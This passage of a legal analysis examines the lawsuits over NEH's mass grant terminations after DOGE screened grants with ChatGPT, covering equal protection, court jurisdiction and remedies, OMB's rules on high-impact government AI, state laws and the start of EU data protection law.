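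The method an agency uses to cut funding may matter as much as what it cuts. In *Thakur*, the Ninth Circuit concluded that the researchers were likely to win their First Amendment claim because the agencies had picked out particular grants regardless of the programmes that funded them. Closing a whole programme would be easier to defend, and software would have a much smaller role in the decision.

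### Sorting projects by race, religion and sex

Equal protection limits the characteristics the government may use to treat people differently. How much it has to prove depends on the characteristic.

| Basis of the classification | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Race, ethnicity, national origin or religion | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Sex, or sexual orientation in the Second Circuit | It is substantially related to an important objective |
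| Most other characteristics | It is rationally related to a legitimate interest |

The government denied classifying grants by protected characteristics, so it argued for the test that was easiest to meet. McMahon thought the evidence plainly contradicted that denial. Fox's keyword list named minority groups, and in hundreds of cases ChatGPT's rationale relied solely on a project's connection with a race, sex or other protected trait.

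McMahon's clearest example is a pair of projects about veterans. The WWII Chinese American GI Project planned discussions about Chinese Americans who had served in wars from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT answered yes, because the project would "uplift and recognize" those veterans. The other project would have brought veterans and serving members of the military together to read comics, poems and other literature about war, with separate forums for people in West Texas. ChatGPT answered no, because the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the answers differed because of the first group's race. A reviewer could have checked both answers against the applications without finding a factual mistake in either.

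The government said it was rewarding merit, cutting waste and ending preferential treatment. McMahon found no evidence that anyone had compared the projects' merit, or that a better applicant had lost out to any of the plaintiffs. She held that the terminations failed even the easiest test, because an agency can't judge whether a project is wasteful from its connection with an ethnic group.

A serious objection to this part of the ruling is that DOGE sorted projects by subject, not grantees by race, so a white historian of the Colfax Massacre would have lost the award too. The grantees can answer with *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969). Akron, Ohio, had made laws against racial discrimination in housing harder to pass than other housing laws, and the Supreme Court treated this as a racial classification even though the rule applied to residents of every race. But the leading opinion in *Schuette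 v. Coalition to Defend Affirmative Action* (2014) read that line of cases narrowly. The First Amendment ruling avoids the objection because it protects the project's speech whatever the author's race.

In the NIH litigation, Judge Young also said the terminations amounted to "racial discrimination, and discrimination against America's LGBTQ community" (Waldman, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*, ProPublica, 2025).

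### Who is responsible for ChatGPT's answers?

The government argued that any viewpoint-based classification came from ChatGPT, not from the government. McMahon rejected this argument and compared it to lawyers blaming a chatbot for invented citations in their briefs. She held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are its own "for constitutional purposes". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and used the answers to justify ending grants.

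The holding applies only if the agency adopts the tool's results, so a flag that nobody acts on would not make the agency liable. It probably covers a classifier bought from a vendor whose criteria the agency never saw, because even though officials did not write the test, they would still have ended grants based on its results. Not knowing how the tool works is a poor excuse under this reasoning, since Fox admitted that he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI from discriminating by race.

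### If staff reject some of the flags

Suppose NEH's staff had read all 1,057 flagged applications and rejected 300 of the flags. No one could then accuse the government of copying ChatGPT's answers wholesale, and 300 grantees would have kept their money. The other 757 would have a stronger claim in one respect, because a person would have read each application and agreed that its viewpoint or its connection with a racial group was a reason to end the grant.

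Review can help more if it produces a different and lawful reason. Under *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a public employer that punished a teacher partly for his speech could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. If a court applied that rule to grants, an agency could defend a termination by showing that it would have ended the award solely because the grantee had misused the money. DOGE could point out that it also ended most of the unflagged grants, but McMahon held that its main reason, their link to the Biden administration, was also unlawful.

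The agency would also have to look for misuse among all its grants, because if it audited only the flagged ones, the unlawful test would still determine who was audited. A safer course is to discard the flags and have people who have not seen them apply a lawful test to every grant.

### If the prompt is neutral but the results track race

Suppose an agency asks a model which projects have "limited public interest". The model flags 80 of the 200 grants that concern minority communities (40%) and 80 of the other 800 (10%). That gap alone would not violate the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a police entrance test that Black applicants failed far more often than white applicants, because nobody had shown a discriminatory purpose. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a discriminatory purpose means that officials acted because of the harm to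 a group, not merely with knowledge of it.

A neutral prompt does not protect an agency whose recorded reasons depend on race. Fox's prompt did not mention race, but ChatGPT's rationales did, and he adopted them. If a tool gives only a score, a grantee would have to prove discriminatory purpose from other evidence, such as officials' emails or a pattern so stark that nothing else explains it. *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) involved such a pattern. San Francisco had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants while granting them to nearly everyone else who applied.

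Human review can help here if someone examines the results as a whole. A reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot notice that the tool flags one group's projects four times as often as others. An agency could also test the tool by changing only the group's name in a description and running it again several times. The two veterans' projects are a rough version of this test, but they differed in more than ethnicity, since one honoured veterans and the other was a reading programme. Replacing "Chinese American" with "West Texas" in the same description would isolate the effect of the name. If the answer consistently changed from yes to no, the agency would have found the problem before ending any grants. If officials saw that result and sent the letters anyway, the grantees would have evidence of discriminatory purpose, although under *Feeney* the officials' knowledge alone would not prove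 it.

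## Which court can hear the case, and what can it order?

A grantee can ask a federal district court to cancel a termination that was unconstitutional or beyond the agency's legal authority. A claim for money owed under the award generally has to go to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington. Judges disagree about which court should hear a claim that a termination was arbitrary under the APA, and two interim Supreme Court orders in 2025 have kept many such claims out of district court. This disagreement affects grants flagged by software because the APA is the main law under which a grantee can challenge an agency's poor reasoning or the fact that nobody checked the flag.

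### Why the choice of court matters

Nobody can sue the United States unless Congress has consented. The APA gives that consent for suits asking a district court to set aside an agency's action, but not for damages claims or for relief that another statute implicitly forbids. The Tucker Act gives consent for money claims based on a contract with the government. The Court of Federal Claims has exclusive jurisdiction over those claims if they exceed $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026). The government argues that a grant is a contract and that ending one is at most a breach, so the Tucker Act implicitly forbids a district court from restoring the grant under the APA.

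If the government is right, grantees lose several remedies. Columbia Law School's *Court of Federal Claims* (2025) explains that the claims court cannot order an agency to carry out an ordinary contract. The court also has no general power to issue injunctions and cannot hear claims under the First Amendment or equal protection.

The reasons for a termination also matter less there. If the historian of the plastics industry sued under the APA, the historian could win by showing that nothing supported the "#DEI" tag, and government lawyers could not substitute a better reason. In a contract case, the historian would have to show that the award's terms did not allow the termination. Under *College Point Boat Corporation v. United States* (1925), a party accused of breaking a contract can usually rely on any excuse that existed at the time, even one it did not know about. The government could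 therefore search the file for a missed report to justify the termination, and the lack of human review would hardly matter.

Contract claims for $10,000 or less can go to either court. William Goldstein's missing instalment was exactly $10,000, so he could sue for it in a district court. A fellow who lost $60,000 could sue there only by giving up the $50,000 above the limit.

### When is a claim really about a contract?

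The usual test comes from *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982). A company that had developed navigation equipment for the Coast Guard sued to stop it from releasing the company's technical data. The federal appeals court in Washington let the case stay in district court, although the two sides had a contract, because the company was relying on trade-secrets law and its own property rights. Judges applying the test consider two things:

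1. **The source of the right.** Does the plaintiff rely on a promise in the contract, or on a statute or the Constitution?
2. **The type of relief.** Does the plaintiff want money, or an order that cancels or stops something the government did?

McMahon held that a case must go to the claims court only if both answers point to a contract.

*Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988) is the grantees' best authority on the second part. A federal agency had refused to reimburse Massachusetts for some Medicaid spending, and the state asked a district court to set the refusal aside. Winning would probably bring the state money, but the Supreme Court allowed the suit because the state wanted the agency to follow the Medicaid statute and any payment was a by-product of that.

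A statute required the federal government to reimburse Massachusetts for Medicaid expenses, but no statute requires NEH to pay Katalin Balog in particular. She has to rely on her humanities fellowship award, which makes her claim look more like one for breach of contract.

### The Supreme Court's two interim orders

In *Department of Education v. California*, states challenged the cancellation of dozens of teacher-training grants. A district judge temporarily ordered the department to restore the grants, including money already due. On 4 April 2025, the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. In a short unsigned opinion, the majority said that the APA probably does not let a district court enforce a contractual obligation to pay money. It also repeated the rule from *Bowen* that a court may set aside an agency's action even if payments follow, but did not explain how to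 tell which rule applies.

*National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* followed on 21 August. NIH had issued guidance against funding research on DEI, gender identity and Covid-19, and had terminated about $800 million in grants. Judge Young, the trial judge, had found that NIH gave no reasoned explanation and never properly defined DEI, and had set aside both the guidance and the terminations.

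The justices split into two groups of four, and Justice Barrett's vote decided each issue. Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh would have suspended Young's whole judgment because they saw the case as a contract dispute. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson would have left all of it in force. Barrett voted with the first group on the terminations and with the second on the guidance, so the terminations took effect again while the guidance stayed blocked. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Points to Contract Law to Justify His Cost-Cutting Moves* reports that she wrote that "logic and law" supported sending the claims to "different forums".

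Suppose an agency issues a policy of ending every award that a language model labels DEI. Under Barrett's division, a grantee could challenge the policy in district court and show that the test was irrational. But Barrett thought that setting aside guidance would not necessarily undo decisions already made under it, so the grantee could win, still have no grant, and have to sue again in the claims court.

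The two cases could not normally run side by side, because a federal statute bars the claims court from hearing a claim while another suit based on substantially the same facts is pending elsewhere. Contract claims also expire after six years, so an NEH grantee who waits for the district court case to finish has until about April 2031 to file. Barrett acknowledged that plaintiffs might have to bring the cases one after the other, but she thought Congress had chosen this system.

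Both orders were interim, and the justices issued them without full briefing or argument. In November 2025, the trial judge in the California case followed Barrett's distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge dismissed the request to restore the grants but kept the challenge to the department's guidance. In a settlement with the NIH plaintiffs, NIH agreed to put a group of their pending applications through its standard review without using the disputed guidance, and the plaintiffs dropped their remaining claims. This gave some researchers the ordinary expert review they had been denied, but it did not cover terminated grants.

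### How lower courts have divided

McMahon kept the NEH case because the grantees relied on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of statutory authority, not on their award terms. She added that if the constitutional claims were sent to the claims court, the grantees would have no court to hear them. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), judges should not read a statute to deny any court review of constitutional claims unless Congress clearly said so.

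McMahon's argument about the type of relief is weaker. She distinguished the Supreme Court's orders partly because the NEH grantees wanted the terminations cancelled, not payment. But Young had also cancelled terminations in the NIH case, and five justices still thought he probably lacked jurisdiction to do so under the APA. The source of the right is the important difference, since the NIH order concerned APA claims and the NEH ruling did not. McMahon also cited Judge Mehta's Vera Institute decision, which supports her on constitutional claims but not APA claims.

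The judge did not decide the APA claims. The Authors Guild's lawyers had conceded that the cases the government cited "appear to foreclose" jurisdiction over those claims, but they preserved the point for appeal.

Appeals courts have reached different results, partly because the plaintiffs asked for different things:

- **Fourth Circuit.** In *Sustainability Institute v. Trump* (2026), it held that a district court had no jurisdiction over APA claims. As McMahon describes the ruling, the trial judge had gone too far by ordering the government to restore access to grant money immediately.
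- **Ninth Circuit.** In *Thakur*, it kept the University of California researchers' First Amendment claim but not their claim about form letters. In *Pacito*, the refugee case, it allowed a district court to hear the dispute because the plaintiffs did not seek back pay or a guarantee of future funding.
- **D.C. Circuit.** The federal appeals court in Washington voted six to four in August to keep blocking the termination of climate grants by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The majority thought that EPA had probably violated the statute that required it to spend the money.

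The last of these is hard to interpret because the D.C. Circuit's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2026) is a brief judgment that does not mention the Tucker Act. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* infers that the court accepted the district court's jurisdiction. This inference is fair because a court without jurisdiction could not have issued the injunction. Chief Judge Srinivasan, one of the four dissenters, would have joined the majority if Congress had not since repealed the statute. He presumably saw no jurisdictional barrier either.

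The climate grants also differ from most others because the government had already paid the money into the grantees' accounts at Citibank. The injunction therefore stopped EPA from taking money back, while a court that restores an NEH fellowship comes closer to ordering a new payment.

In another August ruling, which resembles Barrett's division, a federal appeals court stopped agencies from freezing thousands of grants but said it could not force them to pay (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). An Illinois judge instead split a case by type of claim. The judge sent a dispute over two education grants to the claims court but thought a district court could probably hear the First Amendment claims, according to Law360's *Ill. Judge Says Claims Court Must Hear DEI Grant Fight*.

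The government now wants to limit what district courts can order even in constitutional cases. In October, Michael Velchik, its lawyer in Harvard's case, argued that a district court cannot stop the government from withholding payments under terminated grants. Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the government accepted the court's power over its letters freezing the money, and that the First Amendment gave no reason to treat the termination letters differently. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports both arguments. The judges seemed to doubt the government's position, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*. If they accepted it, a court could declare a termination unconstitutional but do little to reverse it.

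### Could the claims court review an agency's reasoning?

Woolhandler argues that it should, even though she thinks Congress meant district courts to hear grant disputes. She reasons from history that when Congress gives the executive power over public money, that power comes with a duty to use it reasonably, whichever court hears the complaint.

In the NIH litigation, the administration argued that courts could scarcely review its decisions, citing its general discretion over how to allocate funds and the priorities clause in the grant rules. Woolhandler replies that this would let the executive give itself a vast share of Congress's spending power. She does not fully rebut the government's narrower argument that if a grant dispute is a contract claim, the judge should apply contract law, which does not generally require a party to explain its decisions well.

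A grantee could try to bring the agency's reasoning into the case through the duty of good faith, which the law implies in every contract. Woolhandler cites the policy group Governing for Impact as suggesting this approach. But courts presume that officials act in good faith, and in *Am-Pro Protective Agency v. United States* (2002), the appeals court that reviews the claims court required clear and convincing evidence to overcome that presumption. An official who approves 400 flags in an afternoon has been careless, but that does not amount to bad faith. McDonald's email telling DOGE "it's your decision" would be better evidence, because it suggests that the official responsible for the awards never used his judgment.

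A mistaken flag could help the grantee more directly if the award allows termination only on a stated ground, because the judge would then have to decide whether that ground existed. If the agency could terminate only when the award conflicted with its original goals, the plastics historian could win by proving that there was no conflict, without showing how the agency made its mistake.

The claims court might also turn grantees away. In *St. Bernard Parish Government v. United States* (2017), a judge there dismissed a claim over a federal agreement to help clear waterways after Hurricane Katrina, partly because the government received no direct benefit. NEH likewise receives no goods or services when it funds a biography of Larry Kramer. If judges applied that reasoning to fellowships, the government could defeat APA claims in district court by arguing that the awards are contracts, and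 defeat contract claims in the claims court by arguing that they are not.

Congress could end the confusion. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could expressly let district courts restore unlawfully terminated grants, or let the claims court issue injunctions. Congress could also restrict judicial review of grant decisions altogether.

### Cancelling, reconsidering or paying

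| Claim | Court | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|
| The termination was unconstitutional or ultra vires | District court | Declare it unlawful, cancel the notice and forbid a repeat |
| The agency's policy for choosing grants was arbitrary | District court, under Barrett's approach | Set aside the policy |
| A particular termination was arbitrary | Disputed | If a district court can hear it, cancel the termination and send the decision back |
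| The termination broke the award's terms | Court of Federal Claims, above $10,000 | Money |

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the NEH notices and treat them as having no legal effect. The government may not use the unlawful terminations as a reason to spend the money on something else, and it may not end the same grants again on similar grounds. It must also notify every affected grantee of the ruling. But the order does not require immediate payment or decide whether any grantee has a contractual right to money. NEH can still act against a particular grant later on lawful, individual grounds.

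This remedy is less useful to scholars whose grant periods ended before the ruling. Goldstein's ended in August 2025 and Balog's in December. Elizabeth Kadetsky's was to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling. Cancelling the notices formally restored their awards, but McMahon's order does not set new dates for the work, so these scholars may still have to negotiate with NEH or sue for payment.

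McMahon certified a class of people and organisations whose grants NEH had awarded since 20 January 2021 and ended in the mass termination. The class excludes the American Council of Learned Societies, two other scholarly associations and their members, who had their own case. She created one subclass for grants marked DEI and another for the rest.

The government objected that a court would have to examine each grant to see whether DOGE had classified it correctly. McMahon called that "particularly specious", because DOGE had ended grants whether or not the label was right. Her reasoning gives agencies an incentive to review grants individually. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action partly because local managers had made the disputed pay and promotion decisions separately. If 50 programme officers had each judged their own NEH files, the grantees would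 have found it harder to sue as a group. In the claims court, members of a class have to opt in, so many small grantees would probably never join.

In an APA case, a judge would normally cancel the termination and send the decision back to the agency. This remedy best fits a missing review because the agency would have to reconsider the award and could correct a false flag. However, the agency may lawfully reach the same result for a different reason, as the Supreme Court noted in *FEC v. Akins* (1998). A judge can also leave a faulty decision in force while the agency reconsiders it. Under *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), that depends on how serious the fault is and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. For a one-year fellowship, leaving the termination in force could make the new review pointless.

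Columbia Law School notes that there is too little case law to know whether grantees could recover the whole unpaid balance in the claims court. Kadetsky could ask for her $60,000, less anything she saved by not doing the work. The government could answer that the federal rules entitle her only to costs she had properly committed to before the termination, which might be very little for an award that had not started. She would have even more trouble recovering a lost salary, because courts seldom make the government pay for indirect losses.

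### The appeals that could settle the question

The Second Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet on the government's appeal from McMahon's judgment. In May, the judges heard a separate appeal about the closing of NEH offices, but that appeal will not determine whether the mass termination was lawful.

McMahon applied the *Megapulse* test, which the Second Circuit had already used in *Atterbury v. U.S. Marshals Service* (2015). If the Second Circuit agrees with her on any of her three grounds, it may not need to discuss the APA. If it rejects all three, the grantees' undecided APA claims would become their main hope of restoring the awards, and the courts would have to decide whether a district judge can hear those claims.

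The Supreme Court may answer that question first. On 2 November, the government asked it to review the climate-grant ruling, raising the Tucker Act and the effect of Congress's repeal of the programme. Johansson's *EPA climate grants* (2026) reports that the justices had neither accepted nor refused the case by 3 December. According to ABC News' *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions* (2026), about $16 billion is at stake, and the government told the Court that a win could help it defeat other grant lawsuits.

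A ruling that such claims belong in the claims court would leave most grantees with no way to make an agency redo a careless review. A ruling for the climate grantees might be of limited help to others, because the justices could base it on the statute that required EPA to spend the money or on the fact that the government had already paid it out. Neither ground would apply to an NEH fellow still waiting for an instalment.

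## What do US rules on government use of AI add?

The White House budget office, OMB, requires federal agencies to test any AI that drives an important decision, train the people who use it, and offer human review to those it affects. A prompt like Fox's probably falls under these rules. But agencies decide which of their tools the rules cover, and grantees almost certainly cannot sue to enforce them. A grantee can still cite the rules in an APA case as evidence of what a careful agency would have done.

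### What M-25-21 requires

The main rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum (M-25-21) that OMB's director sent to agency heads on 3 April 2025. The strictest apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These interests include civil rights and civil liberties, access to education, employment "and other programs", and access to critical government resources or services.

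An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices. OMB has not applied them to grant terminations, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it could mean for a grant-flagging prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for realistic results and plan for the risks | Run the prompt on sample grants and compare its answers with experts' |
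| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, likely effects and costs, get an independent review, and have an official sign for the risk | Explain why a one-paragraph description is enough to judge a project |
| Monitoring | Check periodically for faults and civil-rights violations | See whether the tool flags some groups' projects far more often |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output | Warn reviewers that a fluent reason may be wrong |
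| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability suited to the use | Hold every letter until a person has checked the flag |
| Appeal | Give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Let the grantee answer the flag |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Ask scholars whether the test makes sense |

An agency cannot skip testing because a vendor keeps its model secret. It must instead query the service and study the answers.

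Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and that officer certifies it. The officer may also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

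M-25-21 excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so it does not cover a simple keyword search such as Fox's "Detection Codes". Even a simple trained classifier, however, counts as AI.

### What changed from the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024). The older memorandum also used the "principal basis" test, but it labeled AI that affected rights separately from AI that affected safety. It also required agencies to notify individuals when the use of AI led to a decision against them. M-25-21 dropped this requirement. For grantees this is probably the most important change, because the federal grant rules do not require a termination notice to mention software either.

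M-24-10 was still in place when Fox ran his prompt in March 2025. President Trump had revoked the Biden order behind it in January, but the Brookings Institution's *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under that order. Agencies had to adopt M-24-10's practices by December 2024, so those practices arguably applied to the NEH screening. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 on 3 April, the day Fox reported that the notices had gone out, and gave agencies another year to comply.

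### Would the rules cover a prompt like Fox's?

M-25-21 covers AI that an agency merely uses as well as AI that it builds or buys, so it applies even when an employee types into a public chatbot such as ChatGPT. Its definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, but ChatGPT is itself an AI product. OMB lets agencies report routine uses, such as drafting and summarising, in bulk. However, its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report a high-impact use individually even if it would otherwise belong on the bulk list. An agency could therefore report using ChatGPT to tidy letters in bulk, but it would have to report individually that it used ChatGPT to give a yes or no on 1,162 grants if that use is high-impact.

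The responsible agency is harder to identify. Fox formally worked for the General Services Administration, but he acted for DOGE and was screening NEH's grants. M-25-21 applies to AI used "by or on behalf of" an agency, and its definition of an agency includes the Executive Office of the President, which contains DOGE. Even if DOGE only gave advice and so was not an agency, as the government has argued, the advice was for NEH, so NEH would be the agency on whose behalf Fox used ChatGPT.

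The agency could also deny that ending an award affects access to a government programme. It could argue that "other programs" means only necessities similar to those the definition lists, which are education, housing, insurance, credit and employment, and that a terminated grantee can still apply for another award. The grantee has the better argument, because the definition covers an "entity" as well as an individual, and losing the rest of an award is plainly a material effect. OMB also presumes that AI is high-impact when it determines "continued eligibility for ongoing benefits", at least for critical benefits. Even if a humanities grant is not critical, the definition lists civil liberties separately, and McMahon held that choosing grants by viewpoint violated the First Amendment.

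These rules protect a university less than they protect a scholar. A tool that flags a university's award can count as high-impact, but the requirement to offer human review and an appeal refers only to "individuals".

If an official signed the termination letter, most disputes are likely to be about whether the flag was a principal basis for the decision. The agency can cite a footnote in M-25-21, under which AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the result. The grantee can reply that a tool may be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". A decision can also have more than one principal basis, since the wording is "a principal basis".

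The most detailed official reading of the test concerns hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), as director of the Office of Personnel Management, called the test "functional, not formal". In his view, AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official reviews the underlying documents and would reach the same result from them. But he said the agency should treat the tool as high-impact if the official merely restates the AI's reason in the record without checking it against the application. Kupor consulted OMB, but his reading is not an official OMB determination and does not cover grants.

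If the same test applied to grants, ChatGPT would count as a principal basis for ending those whose only "DEI Rationale" was ChatGPT's explanation, because nobody had opened the applications. The software would also be a principal basis for the terminations made by the official who approves 400 summaries in an afternoon, even though a court would probably accept that she made the decision. The test would not help the 400 or so NEH grantees whose awards were not flagged.

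DOGE could argue that the flags made no difference because it would have ended nearly all the Biden-era grants anyway, but that argument would help the grantees show that the DEI rationales were a false explanation.

### Which tools agencies have reported

Every civilian agency outside the intelligence community must publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. In the inventories for 2025, agencies reported about 3,600 uses and labelled 12% of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They decided that another 110 were not high-impact, although OMB's rules presumed they were. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" wording could be a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether a tool is part of the decision-making process.

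One of the reported tools searches for grants that conflict with President Trump's orders against DEI. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* reports that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has deployed the tool and lists the software company Palantir as the vendor. HHS did not label it high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out* reports that only two of the nearly 450 uses in HHS's inventory had that label, and neither was in operation.

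HHS may have reasoned that its staff decide which grants to end, but the public has little means of checking this. OMB requires answers about testing, training and appeals only for deployed tools that the agency has labelled high-impact. An agency that does not apply the label therefore does not have to report the facts that would show whether the label was warranted. OMB also does not ask any agency how often its staff reject a tool's output.

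Whether a tool is labeled as affecting rights or safety should depend on how an agency uses it. In its 2024 inventory, HHS listed the *HIV-related grant classifier tool*, which sorts the text of NIH grants into categories, and marked it as affecting neither. That label is reasonable if staff use the categories to track research, but it would be wrong if they used them to choose grants to terminate.

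Compliance with the April 2026 deadline was uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes responses from some of the 28 agencies it contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the risk questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses and pulled back or retired four others. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two uses, which exempted them from the requirements. The National Science Foundation listed no high-impact uses, and the General Services Administration did not classify its uses by risk. HHS had not posted an update. Agencies rarely used waivers, perhaps because they could avoid the requirements more easily by deciding that a tool was not high-impact.

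ChatGPT's role at NEH does not seem to have appeared in any inventory. An early version of NEH's *Artificial Intelligence Notice*, posted under M-24-10, said that the agency used no AI internally and had no plans to. In September 2025, *NEH Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Stewart, 2025) said that NEH was preparing to give its staff AI tools "for the first time". NEH's current notice lists no individually reported uses.

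These statements may be literally true, since Fox was not on NEH's staff. OMB's instructions also leave out a screening that began and ended in March 2025. An agency must list uses that are in development, on trial, in operation or retired as of the December deadline, but a use counts as retired only if the agency listed it the year before.

Under Stewart's plan, NEH must refuse any high-impact use of AI until it can follow the minimum practices. That would rule out another prompt like Fox's if NEH judged it high-impact. But the plan sets rules for NEH's own staff, so it might not stop a team from outside the agency.

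### Can a grantee enforce the memorandum?

A grantee almost certainly cannot enforce M-25-21 directly. A footnote in the memo states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and M-24-10 had the same wording. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an internal manual for Social Security staff had no legal force and did not bind the agency. A grantee could cite *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), in which the Court said that agencies must follow their own procedures when individuals' rights are at stake, even if those procedures are stricter than the law requires. But that argument is weak when the document disclaims any rights.

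OMB has not committed to punishing agencies that don't comply, either. When commenters on the 2024 rules asked it to make budget approvals depend on compliance, OMB (2024) replied that promising such consequences in advance was neither necessary nor appropriate.

The memorandum is more useful as evidence in an APA case. Suppose an agency labels its grant-screening tool high-impact, skips the required testing and ends 300 awards based on the tool's output. The grantees could argue that it was irrational to rely on an untested tool that the agency knew it had to test. The agency would answer that courts may not add procedures to those in the APA. But the grantees would be asking the judge only to consider whether the agency had any good reason to trust the tool, not to impose the memorandum's procedures. Their argument would be weaker if the agency had documented its reasons for deciding that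 the tool was not high-impact. No court appears to have relied on M-25-21 in this way in a grant case.

A grantee who requests AI material for the administrative record, as the NIH grantees did, can also use an inventory entry to find the name of a tool to ask about.

Auditors can investigate but cannot restore a grant. An inspector general can examine how an agency chose which grants to terminate and report to Congress. NEH has an inspector general, but the Executive Office of the President has none of its own, which makes DOGE harder to examine. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has compared the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with federal requirements, but NEH was too small to be included. An audit could still help other grantees by revealing a tool's error rate or showing that nobody measured it.

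### State laws

State laws on automated decisions do not bind federal agencies, but they could apply when a state agency awards its own grants or passes federal money on to local groups.

New York came closest to a general rule on human review. The LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) became law in December 2024. As enacted, it barred state agencies from using automated systems for decisions about public benefits, or other decisions that materially affected people's rights or welfare, without continuing "meaningful human review". Reviewers needed training, an understanding of the system's risks and limits, and authority to change the result. The Act did not specify how long they had to spend or which documents they had to read, so an official who rushed through 400 flags might have complied.

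The legislature amended the Act in early 2025. The amended version focuses on a public inventory of state AI systems and on tools used in employment, and it no longer appears to include the general rule on human review.

Other states' rules cover different uses of AI. Montana's House Bill 178 (2025) requires a person in a responsible position to review certain AI recommendations and decisions. Texas's Senate Bill 1964 (2025) applies its stricter requirements to AI that makes a consequential decision itself or is a "controlling factor" in one, a phrase open to the same dispute as "principal basis". California's inventory law, Assembly Bill 302 (2023), covers high-risk systems that "assist or replace" human discretion, so a tool should still be covered when an official signs the decision. But this broader definition does little if the agencies applying it have a reason not to find high-risk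 systems, and CalMatters reported in 2025 that California's agencies had declared none.

### The Administrative Conference's advice

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency, studies how other agencies make decisions and makes nonbinding recommendations. In a 2020 statement on AI, it warned that staff who rely reflexively on an algorithm's results may in practice hand their discretion to whoever designed the system. At NEH, some of that discretion passed to Fox, who wrote the prompt, and some to ChatGPT.

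The Conference's Recommendation 2024-5, on algorithmic tools in regulatory enforcement, advises agencies to train staff in a tool's limits and to tell people when a tool provided a "meaningful basis" for an action against them. The advice would suit grant terminations for changed priorities well, though these are not really enforcement. "Meaningful basis" is a lower standard than "principal basis", so an agency could not avoid giving notice just by showing that an official had other reasons too.

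No federal statute or regulation responding to the NEH ruling appears to be in force. Congress could use the law that funds a grant programme to require notice when software flags a grant. OMB could add the same duty to the Uniform Guidance, which, unlike M-25-21, agencies have adopted as binding regulations.

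## What do other countries require?

Most European and British rules on automated decisions protect only individuals, so they offer little help to a university that loses a grant after a brief human sign-off, and more to an individual scholar. Both may do better under ordinary administrative law, which in some countries stops an agency from withdrawing an award just because its priorities have changed.

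Suppose a public funder asks a language model which of its 1,000 projects no longer fit its priorities. The model flags a three-year award to a university and a one-year fellowship held by an independent scholar. An official with the legal power to end awards spends about half a minute on each summary and approves every flag. Her letters mention changed priorities but not the model. The outcome in each country depends on when a person must take part in the decision, what that person has to do, whether the rules cover organisations, and what a court or regulator can do about a breach.

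### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

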